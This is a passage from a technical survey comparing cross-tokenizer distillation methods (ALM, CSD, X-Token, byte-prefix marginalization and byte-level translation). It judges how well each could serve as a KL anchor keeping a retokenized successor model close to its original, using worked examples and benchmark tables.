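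X-Token has a second version, which keeps GOLD's structure but allows looser matches. For example, it pairs the student's "Hundreds" with the teacher's "Hund", the first of the two pieces the teacher splits the word into. Which version works better depends on the pair of models. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the full projection scored 3.6 points higher on average over five benchmarks, but with Phi-4-mini, the looser matching scored 1.7 points higher. Sreenivas and colleagues choose between them by checking whether tokens that matter for the task, such as numbers, have a match. A developer can do this for arithmetic, but the tokens that matter for a model's dispositions are much harder to list.

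X-Token can also update its table during training, which raised the average score from 38.4 to 38.9 percent. This would be risky in an anchor, because training could reduce the measured divergence by changing the table instead of keeping the successor close to the reference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACTD*, measured what a projection loses. They mapped each of the teacher's tokens to the first piece into which the student's tokenizer cuts it, then mapped the resulting distribution back, and found that it differed from the original. They also found that the teacher's many unlikely tokens together put a substantial amount of probability in the wrong places. Their method therefore keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens and pushes the student's probability for everything else towards zero. With it, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged about 27 percent on five mathematics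 benchmarks, compared with at most 24.5 percent for the other single-teacher methods across tokenizers. But an anchor built this way would hold the successor to a sharpened version of the original model and penalize it for unusual answers that the original sometimes gave.

### Comparing whole spans

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) introduced Approximate Likelihood Matching (ALM), which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same aligned span. Each model's probability for a span is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in it. For "120", the reference's probability is 0.8 · 1 · 0.5 = 0.4, and the faithful successor gives the same probability to a single token.

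A full KL divergence would need the probability of every span that could have appeared instead. Within one vocabulary this is easy, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. But a span can be any string of bytes, so there are infinitely many alternatives, and computing the probability of one with a different beginning would take another run of the model.

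ALM therefore reduces the alternatives to two outcomes: either the model writes the span that appeared in the text, or it writes something else. With p₀ for the teacher's probability of the span and p for the student's, the loss is

L = Σ [ f(p₀^(1/τ) ‖ p^(1/τ)) + f(1 − p₀^(1/τ) ‖ 1 − p^(1/τ)) ], summed over the aligned spans

The function f determines the type of divergence. It has the form f(a ‖ b) = b · g(a/b), where g is a convex function. Divergences of this form are called f-divergences. Minixhofer and colleagues mainly use the KL divergence, for which f(a ‖ b) = a · log(a/b). The loss is lowest when the two probabilities are equal.

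With τ = 1, the loss for "120" is zero for the faithful successor. For the altered one, it is

0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.105 nats

This is less than the true 0.139 nats, because the other three amounts have merged into "something else" and the change in $125 is partly hidden. For a single fixed span with τ = 1, the data-processing inequality implies that the two-outcome form is a lower bound on the full divergence, since merging outcomes can't increase a divergence. Minixhofer and colleagues call it an upper bound. Over many texts, the loss picks up more of the difference, because some contain $125 and others $50.

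The number τ determines how much weight unlikely spans get. The probability of a long span is a product of many factors below one, so long spans have little effect on training when τ = 1. A larger τ brings their probabilities closer to one and gives them more influence. Minixhofer and colleagues used τ = 100 in their main experiments, although a later test gave slightly better results with τ = 5 (an average of 56.3 percent, against 55.5). One reason to use τ = 1 for an anchor is that p and 1 − p are the probabilities of real events only at that value, so the loss is then a KL divergence between the two models.

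Minixhofer and colleagues tested ALM in ordinary distillation by training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on mathematics, with a specialized 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The student averaged 52.6 percent on two benchmarks with ALM alone, 53.3 percent with ALM and standard training on the same texts, and 51.7 percent with standard training alone. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the gain from ALM is small relative to the noise.

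### The correction for tokenization bias

Multiplying token probabilities is not quite enough, because a token can carry information about the text that follows it. This is called tokenization bias. For example, the successor's tokenizer groups up to three digits, so it produces the token "12" only if no third digit follows. After the reference's tokens "1" and "2", the amount could still be $12, $120 or $125.

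In the sentence "Pay $12 now", the reference gives the tokens "1" and "2" a joint probability of 0.8, and the faithful successor gives "12" a probability of 0.2. Without a correction, ALM would compute a loss of 0.83 nats for two models that agree completely.

The correction multiplies each span's probability by the probability that the span ends there. To get the second probability, the program adds up the probabilities of all next tokens that begin with a boundary character, such as a space or a line break. For the reference, the product is 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2. The successor assigns probability 1 to a space after "12", so its span probability stays at 0.2, and the loss falls to zero. The correction adds almost no computation, since both models have already computed the next-token probabilities.

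If the teacher gives a span boundary a very low probability, the corrected probability is close to zero and hard to compare. ALM therefore skips spans where the teacher's boundary probability is below a threshold, normally 0.1. In a test that moved Gemma 2 to a new tokenizer, the correction raised the average score from 54.1 to 55.5 percent, and the threshold added another 0.1 points.

ALM corrects the end of a span but not the text that precedes it. In "Pay $12 now", the next span is " now". The successor has already read a token that rules out another digit, so it gives " now" a probability of 1. The reference has read only "1" and "2", so it gives " now" a probability of 0.25. The two models appear to disagree at this span even though they produce the same texts equally often. An anchor with this error would train the successor to change a prediction that is already right.

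### Adding the alternatives back

Yang and colleagues' Common-Support Distillation (CSD) replaces ALM's two outcomes with a longer list. If a span has one token on each side, the list contains every token that the two vocabularies share. If one side has a single token and the other has several, CSD varies only the last of the several tokens. For "120", which the reference splits into "1", "2" and "0", CSD keeps "1" and "2" fixed and lists everything from "120" to "129". Both models have already computed the probabilities CSD needs. A final entry, the residual, collects the remaining probability, so each model's list adds up to one.

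In the example, the reference has 0.4 on "120", 0.2 on "125" and 0.4 in the residual. The altered successor has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The forward KL is 0.139 nats, which equals the true text-level divergence because the altered successor changed only amounts that begin with "12". A successor that shifted probability from $12 to $50 would look unchanged at this span, since both amounts are in the residual. CSD also has no correction for tokenization bias, so at "$12" it would still compare 0.8 with 0.2.

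| Method | Faithful successor | Altered successor |
|---|---|---|
| True text-level forward KL | 0 | 0.139 |
| ULD (sum of absolute differences) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GOLD | very large | very large |
| X-Token, full projection | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| ALM, τ = 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| CSD with forward KL | 0 | 0.139 |

The ULD, GOLD and X-Token values are for the position after "Pay $", and the ALM and CSD values are for the span "120".

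When both sides of a span have several tokens, CSD uses only the span that appeared and the residual, much like ALM. Yang and colleagues also tried listing the alternatives for these spans, but training steps took about three to four times as long and the average score fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Such spans make up at most 1.6 percent of the total.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two students of about 1 billion parameters, each with two teachers. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

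| Teacher → student | No teacher | ULD | GOLD | X-Token | ALM | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Llama-3.2-1B | 30.8 | 29.2 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
| Phi-4-mini → Llama-3.2-1B | 30.8 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma3-1B | 25.2 | 21.5 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| Phi-4-mini → Gemma3-1B | 25.2 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |

CSD came first each time, but its designers ran the comparison, and the other methods rank differently across research groups. ALM matched or beat ULD in all four of these tests, while Zhang and colleagues found ULD ahead of ALM with all three of their teachers. The benchmarks also measure what the student learned rather than how close its distribution came to the teacher's. A method can produce good scores with a poor estimate of divergence, so these results are weak evidence of which method would make the most accurate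 anchor.

### How much the shared tokens already cover

Hou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud examined whether handling mismatched spans is worthwhile. They started from a strict method that uses only positions where one student token and one teacher token cover the same text. At each of these positions, it keeps only the tokens in both vocabularies, rescales their probabilities under each model to sum to one, and computes the reverse KL. The student writes the responses itself. This method is the closest in this section to an ordinary KL penalty.

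The experiments tested three pairs of models on 20,000 prompts, half in mathematics and half in programming. Each training run had 100 steps, with 512 responses per step.

| Teacher → student | Vocabulary overlap | Student tokens aligned one to one | Teacher's probability on shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64.3% | 93.6% | 99.73% |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Phi-4-mini | 39.5% | 97.0% | 99.69% |
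| Granite-4.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.9% | 85.6% | 99.90% |

The overlap is the Jaccard index of the two vocabularies. The last column is an average over the one-to-one positions in responses the students generated before training.

Vocabulary overlap turned out to be a poor guide to how well two tokenizers align in practice. Granite and Phi have the smallest overlap but the highest share of aligned tokens. Phi's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries and Granite's only 100,000, so about half of Phi's entries can't have a counterpart in Granite's. But a vocabulary count gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the", and models mostly use common tokens.

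Probability within the shared vocabulary is also concentrated in a few tokens. The student's 16 most probable shared tokens held at least 93.5 percent of the teacher's probability on average. Training on only those 16 kept at least 96 percent of the improvement from training on all shared tokens.

Hou and colleagues then added a loss for the spans that don't align one to one. For each of these spans, it squares the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

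span loss = Σ (log p − log p₀)²

They tried six weights for this loss with each of the three pairs. Every setting covered all the student's text but scored lower than the strict method.

| Teacher → student | Before training | Strict method | With the span loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.96 | 32.86 | 31.66 to 32.47 |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Phi-4-mini | 36.55 | 42.49 | 41.42 to 42.09 |
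| Granite-4.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.56 | 47.35 | 46.51 to 47.08 |

The scores are percentages that weight mathematics and programming equally. Accuracy fell in all 18 settings, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. A result this consistent is unlikely to be pure noise, although the settings are not independent tests, because the six settings for each pair share a baseline.

To look for a cause, Hou and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which each would change the student's weights. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. For two of the pairs, the cosine stayed between −0.02 and 0.07. For Granite and Qwen, it rose from −0.36, where the losses partly opposed each other, to about zero. The span loss's gradient also grew relative to the strict loss's. For Qwen and Llama, it went from 0.3 to 1.9 times as large.

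Hou and colleagues suggest that this combination may help explain the lower scores. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a cosine near zero could also mean that the spans contain useful information that the other positions lack. Late in training, even the gradients from two random halves of the one-to-one positions agreed only weakly, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.25.

The form of the span loss may be a better explanation. It has no correction for tokenization bias, so at "$12" it would penalize the faithful successor by (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2)², or about 1.9. It also uses only the probability of the span the student wrote and ignores the alternatives. Results from CSD support this explanation. In one test, giving mismatched spans five times the weight of the others raised the average score from 32.9 to 33.8 percent. That test used a fixed collection of texts and smaller models, so the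 two studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the effect of covering more text depends on how the loss treats it.

### What an anchor would miss

Hou and colleagues' results make a strong case for using only one-to-one positions in distillation. A student can do well without learning from 3 to 14 percent of its tokens. None of these studies tested this restriction for anchoring, but an anchor that skips those tokens would presumably leave the same kind of gap as the positions Wang and colleagues leave out, because a reward could change the model's predictions there without a penalty.

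In "Pay $120 now", for example, three of the successor's four tokens align one to one, so coverage is 75 percent. The strict method compares the models at "Pay", " $" and " now" but skips the amount. A successor that had learned to output $999 every time would incur no penalty for it.

Rescaling the probabilities also hides changes at the remaining positions. Suppose the reference gives unshared tokens a total of 0.3 percent at one position, and training raises the successor's total to 50 percent without changing the proportions among the shared tokens. If the successor then writes a shared token, the rescaled distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. If it writes an unshared token, the position no longer aligns one to one and the program skips it. The successor is not penalized in either case. With a residual entry like CSD's, the reverse KL at that position would be about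 2.2 nats. An anchor needs such an entry even if adding one doesn't change a student's scores.

The high coverage in these experiments may also fall when the student is trained with a reward. During Hou and colleagues' training runs, the share of the student's tokens that aligned one to one changed by at most 1.4 points between the stages they compared. But distillation does not push the student towards text that the loss ignores, whereas a reward could if the best-graded responses happen to contain many numbers or unusual words.

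How much this matters depends on what the uncovered text contains. Yang and colleagues found that common tokens without a counterpart included numbers such as "10" and "20" in mathematics, and line breaks and indentation in Python code. Refusals and apologies in English use mostly common words, which different tokenizers tend to split the same way. Anchoring the new model only where tokens match one-to-one would therefore probably preserve its conversational behaviour in English better than its handling of numbers or code. The anchor may be weaker still in languages the new tokenizer was redesigned for, but these studies worked mainly in English.

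The lower scores with the span loss are also weaker evidence against using it in an anchor, because Hou and colleagues didn't report whether it brought the two models' distributions closer together at the mismatched spans. If it did, a developer might well accept losing about one point of accuracy. A developer who doesn't want to train on these spans can still record their log-ratios, without extra runs of either model, to watch for drift that the penalty misses.

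## Translating the old model's probabilities into the new vocabulary

If a penalty applies only where two models' tokens line up, training on a reward can change the rest of the text freely. Translation avoids this by using the old model's probabilities to compute one for every token in the new vocabulary, so the ordinary KL penalty can apply at every position. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, again for distillation.

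Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, define what a correct translation should compute. Suppose the old model writes a text and the new tokenizer cuts that text into its own tokens. The translated probability of a token sequence e is the probability that the result begins with e:

P₀(e) = Pr[the new encoding of the old model's text begins with e]

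Dividing two such values gives the probability that a token t comes next:

P₀(t | e) = P₀(e followed by t) / P₀(e)

In the "Pay $120 now" example, the reference writes numbers digit by digit, while the successor has tokens of up to three digits. After "Pay $", the translated reference assigns a probability of 0.4 to "120" and 0.2 each to "125", "12" and "50". A faithful successor assigns the same four probabilities, so the divergence is correctly zero.

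When the translated probabilities are multiplied along a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the old model's probability for the finished text. If the successor writes only canonical tokenizations, the token-level divergences therefore sum to the text-level divergence. A noncanonical sequence has a translated probability of zero, because the new tokenizer would never produce it, so its log-ratio would be infinite. Re-encoding the successor's text before scoring either model avoids this.

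### Why the old model's next-token probabilities mislead

Because of tokenization bias, it does not work to encode the text so far with the old tokenizer and read off the old model's next-token probabilities.

Phan and colleagues give an example with Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "111+11=12" into "111", "+", "11", "=" and "12". The correct answer is 122, so a successor that writes one byte at a time should write "2" next. But Llama 3 will never write "2" here, because "122" is a single token in its vocabulary and its training text never contains the token "12" followed by the token "2". A penalty based on the shortcut would train the successor to give the correct byte almost no probability.

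Suppose that after "111+11=", Llama 3 gives "122" a probability of 0.9, "121" a probability of 0.06 and "12" a probability of 0.04. All three begin with "12", so after "12" a correct translation gives "2" a probability of 0.9 as the next byte, "1" a probability of 0.06, and the end of the number a probability of 0.04. These probabilities all come from the old model's distribution after "111+11=", one token earlier than the distribution the shortcut uses.

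Words cause the same problem. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". It continued with "one-eyed man is king", and the first token, which includes the space before "one", had a probability of 0.98. They then added a space to the end of the prompt. The probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and GPT-2 continued with "ills of the world". In its training text, the space before a word is nearly always part of the word's token, so GPT-2 predicts something unusual after a separate space.

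### Converting tokens to characters

The remedy is to consider every token sequence that agrees with the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of it. Vieira and colleagues say that a token sequence covers a string if its text begins with the string and would no longer do so without the last token. The probability that the model's text begins with the string s is the sum over all these sequences:

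P(text begins with s) = Σ π(t), over every t that covers s

The probability of the next character is then the sum for the longer string divided by the sum for the shorter one.

For GPT-2, 36,608 token sequences cover the unfinished phrase "Hello, worl". The sequence that ends with the token " world" has about 98 percent of the total probability, so "d" is by far the most likely next letter. Removing the last token of the prompt and letting the model complete the rest is simpler, but it fails here because GPT-2's tokenizer puts the final "l" in its own token. The model writes the "l" again and then produces "worlwide".

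The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidates at each step. The beam width K limits how many token histories the program follows, and the running time grows in proportion to the text's length. They tested four models on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text and measured error as the distance from the result with K = 128.

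| Model | K | Error per byte (Jensen-Shannon distance) | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 0.00004 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.00016 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.00004 | 27 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 8 | 0.00004 | 17 |

So a narrow beam is accurate enough for most purposes, although the comparison would miss any error also present at K = 128. Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 27 bytes per second, scoring a 4,000-byte response takes about two and a half minutes, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for training, where each step may require scoring hundreds of responses. A model trained with a tokenizer that deliberately varies how it splits text would also need wider beams, because the probability would be spread over more token sequences.

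In the same test, scoring only the canonical tokens for Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.66 bits per byte, while the beam search gave 0.53, about 19 percent less. Chirkova and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.0 percent for older models. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the test used a small sample of 4,000 bytes. If the larger gap is typical, canonical scoring could overstate the divergence from the reference by about 130 bits over a 1,000-byte response, far more than the divergence Amini and colleagues measured. A developer should measure the gap on the successor's own text before relying on canonical scores.

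### Distilling through bytes

A program that can compute the old model's byte probabilities could build token probabilities for the new vocabulary by multiplying the probabilities of each token's bytes. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) rejected this approach in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*. It requires a separate product for each of the 30,000 to 250,000 tokens in the new vocabulary at every position, and any error in the byte probabilities compounds in the product.

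Tokenization bias would also make the products wrong, even if the byte probabilities were perfect. After "Pay $", the reference's text continues with "12" 80 percent of the time, so the product for the token "12" is 0.8. The successor should write that token only 20 percent of the time, because $120 and $125 have their own tokens. The products for "1", "12", "120", "125", "5" and "50" add up to 2.6, so they aren't a probability distribution.

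Singh and colleagues, at MediaTek Research, compare the models' byte predictions instead. They add ten small output layers to the student, each predicting one of the next ten bytes, and compute the teacher's byte probabilities in advance using Vieira and colleagues' approximation. The student is then trained to minimize the KL divergence between its byte predictions and the teacher's, along with the ordinary losses for predicting the next token and the next bytes. After training, they remove the extra layers and keep the normal token output.

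This design would do little to keep the new model close to its original. The penalty acts on layers that the finished model no longer has, so the token output could change while the byte predictions stay close to the teacher's. The divergence would also be positive wherever neighbouring bytes depend on each other, even for a student that wrote exactly the same texts as the teacher. This is because each new layer predicts its byte only from the preceding tokens, while the teacher's probability for the third byte of a token, for example, also depends on the first two.

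In one experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced Llama 3.2 3B's tokenizer with Qwen2's and used the original model as the teacher. This is close to the case of a new model being trained to stay near its original. They trained the modified model on general instructions and answers, and compared several methods.

| Model or method | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
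| Original model | 60.5 | 66.3 |
| Training on the texts alone | 57.1 | 26.7 |
| Byte-level distillation | 58.3 | 30.6 |
| ALM with training on the texts | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Pairing tokens by edit distance | 58.2 | 62.8 |

All the methods preserved most of the model's knowledge, and the three distillation methods had almost the same MMLU scores. But byte-level distillation lost more than half of the model's instruction-following score, while ALM kept most of it. The instruction-following result is more informative for an anchor than the usual benchmark results, because following instructions is closer to the kind of behaviour an anchor should preserve.

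Results in the other experiments were mixed. When Singh and colleagues converted the Llama model to a byte vocabulary, every method lost about 21 points on MMLU, and IFEval scores fell to between 24 and 32. In ordinary distillation from an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model to Gemma 2 2B, the byte method scored 62.6 percent on GSM8K and ALM scored 61.6 percent, but the difference was smaller than the error of either score. On harder problems, training on the texts alone did best.

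### When the new vocabulary is part of the old one

Phan and colleagues translate the old model's probabilities directly into probabilities over the new tokens. Their method, which is exact and takes little compute, applies when the new vocabulary is nested in the old one. A developer gets such a vocabulary by stopping byte-pair encoding after fewer merges. The full tokenizer can then take text encoded in the smaller vocabulary and apply the remaining merges.

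Suppose the old vocabulary contains a, b, ab and aba, and the new one lacks only aba. The new model's sequence "a", "ab" then corresponds to two sequences in the old vocabulary: "a", "ab" and "a", "aba", whose text the new tokenizer would split into "a", "ab", "a". The translated probability is the sum of the old model's probabilities for these two sequences. In general, it's the sum over all old sequences that cover the new one. This rule extends the conversion to characters from single bytes to longer units.

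When the new sequence grows by one token, the program updates the existing sum by keeping the old sequences whose last token continues in a way that matches the added token and discarding the others. It then runs the old model once on the old encoding of the text so far to get the probability of every old token that could come next. Using a precomputed table of which old tokens begin with each new token, it adds up their probabilities to complete the next-token distribution, which is needed in full to compute an exact KL divergence at each position. Each new token requires one run of the old model, however large the vocabularies are.

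The method is exact only if every sequence the old model generates is canonical, and the 19 percent gap for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that this assumption can matter.

Phan and colleagues tested nested vocabularies by shrinking the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 151,643 entries to between 16,000 and 64,000. The 32,000-entry version used 12 percent less memory. After distillation from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, combined with training on solved problems, it scored 63.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 58.1 for the original model and 61.1 for the smaller vocabulary with ALM and the same training. With a programming model as the teacher, the 32,000-entry version matched or nearly matched the original on two coding tests.

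This case is uncommon because a new model rarely has a smaller vocabulary than the old one. The main exception is a new model that reads and writes bytes, such as the converted Qwen3.8-27B. Every byte-pair vocabulary is built from bytes, so translating the old model's probabilities into byte probabilities takes one run of the old model per byte.

### When the two vocabularies differ

For any other pair of byte-pair vocabularies, Phan and colleagues first convert the old model to bytes and then build the new vocabulary one merged token at a time. When a merge creates "120" from "12" and "0", the token "12" can no longer come before "0", so its probability falls by the probability of "120". In the running example, the text after "Pay $" has a 0.8 probability of beginning with "12". Subtracting 0.4 for "120" and 0.2 for "125" leaves the correct probability of 0.2 for the token "12".

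Each subtracted term may need further subtractions for merges of its own. The calculation always finishes, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of merges. Phan and colleagues therefore approximate it with another beam search. To find the probability of the token "12", the program first computes the probability that the old model's text begins with those two digits. It then generates likely continuations up to the next space, such as "12", "120" and "125", cuts each one with the new tokenizer, and subtracts the probabilities of those whose first token isn't "12". The search can stop at a space because most tokenizers allow a space only at the start of a token, so later text doesn't affect how they cut the word.

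If the search misses a continuation, it subtracts too little. If it missed "125", for example, the estimate for "12" would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The reference's probability would then be too high, so an anchor would understate the divergence for the tokens the successor wrote.

Phan and colleagues checked the approximation by converting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to bytes and back to its own vocabulary, and the results closely matched the model's true next-token probabilities. Each query took about half a second and returned the probability of one token. At that rate, computing the probabilities of all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.5's vocabulary would take about 34 hours for a single position.

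For distillation, they therefore scored only five tokens per position: the correct one, the student's most probable one and three from the search. They grouped the remaining probability into a single residual. If only the correct token is scored, this loss has the same two-outcome form as ALM, but with a more accurate correction for tokenization bias.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the teacher and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct as the student, a pair with little vocabulary overlap. The student scored 52.3 percent on GSM8K before training. Training on the solutions alone lowered its score to 47.9, while ALM with the same training raised it to 53.5 and the new method to 55.6. The new method's lead of about two points over ALM is encouraging, but a single run can't show which is better, because Singh and colleagues' scores on the same benchmark had errors of about 1.3 points each.

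The general method takes less computation for an anchor than for distillation, because the plain estimate of the divergence requires only the probabilities of the tokens the successor generated. A response of 1,000 tokens would still take about eight minutes. If the developer needs only the total for the response, the tokens don't need to be translated individually, since the product of their translated probabilities equals the old model's probability for the whole text. Translation is mainly useful for showing where in the response the two models differ and for computing exact divergences at individual positions.

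### Byte-prefix marginalization

Wang and colleagues designed byte-prefix marginalization (BPM), a faster approximation for on-policy distillation. It gives each old token's probability to the longest new token that matches the start of the old token's bytes. Suppose the teacher's next-token probabilities are 0.38 for "the", 0.22 for "then", 0.12 for "they", 0.10 for "a" and 0.08 for "an", with another 0.10 on tokens that have no match. If the student's vocabulary lacks "then" and "they", BPM adds their probabilities to "the", for a total of 0.72. The tokens "a" and "an" keep their own probabilities, and the unmatched 0.10 goes into a residual, so the probabilities still sum to one. SimCT would leave 44 percent of the teacher's probability unused in this example.

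The steps are as follows:

1. Before training, the program finds the matching new token for every old token. This table depends only on the two vocabularies.
2. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores the same text once in its own tokens.
3. Where both tokenizers place a boundary, the program uses the table to add up the teacher's probabilities.
4. Where a student token begins inside a teacher token, the program keeps only the teacher tokens that agree with the bytes already written and rescales their probabilities. It then matches the remaining bytes.
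5. Where one student token extends over several teacher tokens, the program multiplies the teacher's probabilities along the path it took through the text. It assigns the product to the student token and subtracts the same amount elsewhere.

Step 5 gives only a lower bound, because the teacher could have produced the same bytes with other tokens. Wang and colleagues also leave out the few positions that can't be aligned. Together, these cases make up less than one percent of positions. For the Qwen3-32B teacher, 99.65 percent of positions had one token on each side. For the other two teachers, GLM-Z1-9B and MiniMax-M2.7, it was about 94 to 95 percent, and most of the rest had a teacher token such as "10" that the student split into two.

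Wang and colleagues prove that BPM is exact at the other positions, which make up more than 99 percent of the total. The proof assumes that the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Byte-pair encoding instead applies merges in a fixed order, so it occasionally takes a shorter token. Wang and colleagues found no difference when they compared individual positions, but they didn't prove a limit on the error.

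"Exact" also has a narrower meaning here than in Phan and colleagues' definition. At a position with one token on each side, BPM uses only the teacher's next-token probabilities and ignores how the text would continue. If the running example had $7 in place of $50, the reference's first digit would be "1" with probability 0.8 and "7" with probability 0.2. When the successor writes "$7", both tokenizers use one token for the 7, so BPM counts the position as exact. Its target gives 0.8 to the token "1", but a faithful successor hardly ever writes that token because it uses the tokens "120", "125" or "12" instead.

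The error arises when the new tokens are longer than the old ones, but not when they're shorter, because one old token then contains all the information BPM needs. Wang and colleagues classified each position by the token the student generated and not by the alternatives, so their count doesn't reveal the problem. The effect is probably small for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-2B, whose tokenizers split mathematics and code almost identically. It could be larger in a language for which the successor's vocabulary has many new, longer tokens.

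### Results with three teachers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B separately with each of the three teachers. They used 20,000 prompts, half in mathematics and half in programming, and let the student generate up to 27,648 tokens per response. The scores are averages over three mathematics and three programming benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | Best other method | BPM | Share of the gap closed by BPM |
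|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 24.7 | 35.3 (SimCT) | 39.0 | 33.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 24.7 | 34.9 (training on the teacher's answers) | 41.5 | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 24.7 | 32.8 (ULD) | 38.7 | 34.4% |

BPM beat the best alternative by 3.7 to 6.6 points. Part of this lead comes from choosing the best of three divergences, which was forward KL for every teacher. With the default, a symmetric mixture of forward and reverse KL, BPM led by only 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points. Wang and colleagues trained each version once and used the same benchmarks to select the checkpoints, so the exact margins are uncertain.

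Reverse KL, the usual choice for an anchor, had the lowest scores of the three with GLM-Z1-9B and MiniMax-M2.7. With MiniMax-M2.7, training eventually collapsed. By step 155, more than 99 percent of the student's answers to contest problems ran to the length limit, and repetition made up 56 percent of their tokens. This happened with a teacher and no separate reward, so it doesn't show that a reverse-KL anchor would fail the same way, but it is a reason to test reverse KL before using BPM in an anchor.

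The reverse KL in these experiments was also a softened version. It compared the student with a mixture of 90 percent target and 10 percent student, which keeps the loss finite when the target gives a token zero probability. But the student's probability can then never be more than ten times the mixture's, so the loss can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, at any position. An anchor with this cap would limit the penalty for each departure, and a large enough reward could outweigh it. The cap also doesn't remove the error in the $7 example, where a faithful successor would be penalized by about 1.8 nats even though it doesn't really differ from the original.

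### Spaces and markers

The most serious failure in these experiments came from spaces in code. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, and tokenizers differ in how they group the spaces. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher and the default divergence, the student's programs improved during the first pass through the training data but got worse from about step 113 of 156. In a separate test, the share of programs that passed fell from 49 to 9 percent, and 84 percent had broken indentation. One program had a correct algorithm, but its indentation drifted from five spaces to seven, eight and nine.

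At these positions, the target reflected how the teacher groups spaces more than how far it would indent. If the teacher writes eight spaces as two tokens of four, for example, a target based only on the next token can appear to favor an indent of four. Wang and colleagues left out every position where the student's token consisted only of spaces or tabs, about 3.5 percent of the aligned positions in code, and the broken indentation disappeared. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen positions didn't help, which is good evidence that the spaces were the cause.

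Step 5 affects very few positions, but it matters for the end-of-reasoning marker, which is one token for the student and three for GLM-Z1-9B. Without this correction, the target gave the marker almost no probability, because hardly any single teacher token begins with all its bytes. The student would have learned never to finish reasoning, so the user would have got no answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the teacher gives the first piece a probability of 0.7, the second 0.9 and the beginning of the third 0.95. Multiplying them raises the target for the whole marker to about 0.60.

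The tokens that end a response need separate treatment because they don't correspond to any text. If a program treats the student's stop token as ordinary characters, the teacher gives those characters almost no probability, and the student learns to keep writing. A model's official settings may not identify the right token. GLM-Z1-9B's settings list an end-of-text token, but in its chat format the model ends its turn with the marker that opens the user's next turn. A program that looked only for the listed token would never find the one the teacher uses to stop.

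Wang and colleagues therefore collect the possible stop tokens from the tokenizer, the generation settings and the chat format, and assign their combined probability to the stop token the student used. They also put the response into the teacher's own chat format before scoring it. With the Qwen3-32B teacher, the share of responses to the AIME 2026 mathematics contest that reached the length limit fell from 97 percent before training to 34 percent after, compared with 49 to 62 percent after training with the other on-policy methods.

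An extra forward-KL loss applies at the end of each response, because the other divergences barely affect a token whose probability has already fallen close to zero. An ordinary reverse-KL anchor has the same weakness. If a reward for long answers has trained the successor almost never to stop, the anchor provides hardly any gradient to make stopping likely again. Developers should therefore check the probability of stopping separately.

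The anchor also doesn't constrain the masked spaces, though this is probably harmless if the reward includes running the code. Other text that tokenizers group in unusual ways might need masks too. Small, repeated errors can also do damage that is slow to appear. In the failure with spaces, the damage became visible only after more than 100 steps, and the student's mathematics remained stable throughout.

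### When a collapsed model looks close

Wang and colleagues also measured how close the students came to their teachers. The results for GLM-Z1-9B show how misleading this measurement can be. The middle column gives the teacher's bits per byte on text the student wrote, and the last column gives the student's bits per byte on text the teacher wrote. Lower values are supposed to mean that the models are closer.

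| Student | Teacher scoring the student's text | Student scoring the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.449 | 0.242 |
| SimCT | 0.155 | 0.248 |
| ULD | 0.231 | 0.241 |
| GOLD | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| BPM | 0.250 | 0.237 |

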